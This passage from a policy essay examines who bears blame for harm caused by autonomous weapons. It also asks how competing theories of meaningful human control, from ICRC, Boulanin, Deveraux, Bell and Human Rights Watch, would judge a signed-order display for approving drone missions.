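The worry about blame is harder to answer. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) describes a "responsibility gap", in which it may be unclear whether the programmer, the commander or the manufacturer should answer for unintended harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A signed order appears to close the gap by identifying the official who approved it, but that official could be the wrong person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. If the drones hit a bus, the official had perhaps two minutes and six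 lines of text to go on, while the manufacturer may have known for months that the classifier confused buses with troop carriers.

Blame under the law of command responsibility depends, as Miller explains, on what a commander knew or should have known and whether she took reasonable steps. Signing an order therefore doesn't automatically put the blame on her. If senior officers gave her a false account of the weapon's reliability, they may be responsible for failing to train her properly.

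The ministry should store exactly what the official's screen showed, along with the test results and warnings she had received, because this record could protect her. If the screen displayed an error rate of 1% when tests had found 10%, investigators could trace who supplied the lower figure. The official also needs enough time to review the order and the freedom to refuse it without harming her career, because if she has neither, her signature mostly protects her superiors.

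### What theories of human control imply

Governments have not agreed on how much human control the use of autonomous weapons requires. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the mandate. A group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. A ministry that designed a signing device now would have to choose among competing views of how much control is required.

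SIPRI and the ICRC look for control mainly in limits on how a force uses the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues combine limits on the weapon itself, control of its surroundings, and a person's ability to supervise and intervene. A signed screen is well suited to showing the weapon's limits, such as its area, its targets and how long it may operate. It can also show controls on the surroundings, such as a road closure, but people have to put them in place. Supervision happens after the signature, so on this view a signed screen would be a useful part of human control but far from all of it.

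The ICRC also wants limits that no official could waive. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profiles represent people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus, for example, may be a lawful target while it carries troops but be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A ministry that accepted these rules could build them into the order format, so that the device could not express "people" or "buses" as a target class.

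In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) places human control much earlier in the process. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux also argues that when a staff certified to use such weapons plans a lawful attack, that planning should count as appropriate human judgment. A signed screen would fit this approach well because it could display the items on Deveraux's proposed planning checklist, including flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

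However, Deveraux would probably object to sending every order to a board of senior officials. The monograph warns that holding release authority at the highest levels would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon, and it suggests letting brigades or even battalions use the less controversial systems. Many more people would then need signing devices, all of which the ministry would have to protect.

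This view makes control too easy to achieve. People design landmines and choose where to lay them, but it would be odd to say that anyone controls a mine when a farmer steps on it twenty years later. Deveraux does call for restrictions, training and investigations, and these do more to establish control than the claim that a human is always involved. The view also assumes that the weapon receives the mission the staff planned, which a trusted display helps to ensure.

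Bell also asks for four things during the mission: awareness of the situation, a system whose actions people can interpret, the ability to intervene, and clear accountability. A signed screen would help mainly with accountability. When the enemy cuts communications, Bell would allow only limited responses under strict conditions programmed in advance. The device could show those conditions before the official signed.

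The most demanding view requires human judgment on each attack. In a strict version that Boulanin and colleagues describe, a person must actively reason about every use of force. This would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against unoccupied military targets such as missiles. The reason is partly moral. When a machine kills someone because sensor data fit a profile, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and more accurate sensors would not change that.

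Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and on those that target people.

People who hold the strict view would say that signing the valley order does not approve any attack, because the official has not considered any specific target. They might accept a signed screen if the drones had to send her an image and location for each proposed target and wait for her signature. At two minutes each, 12 requests would take 24 minutes of a 90-minute mission. That is feasible while the radio link works, but the drones could not attack if the enemy jammed it.
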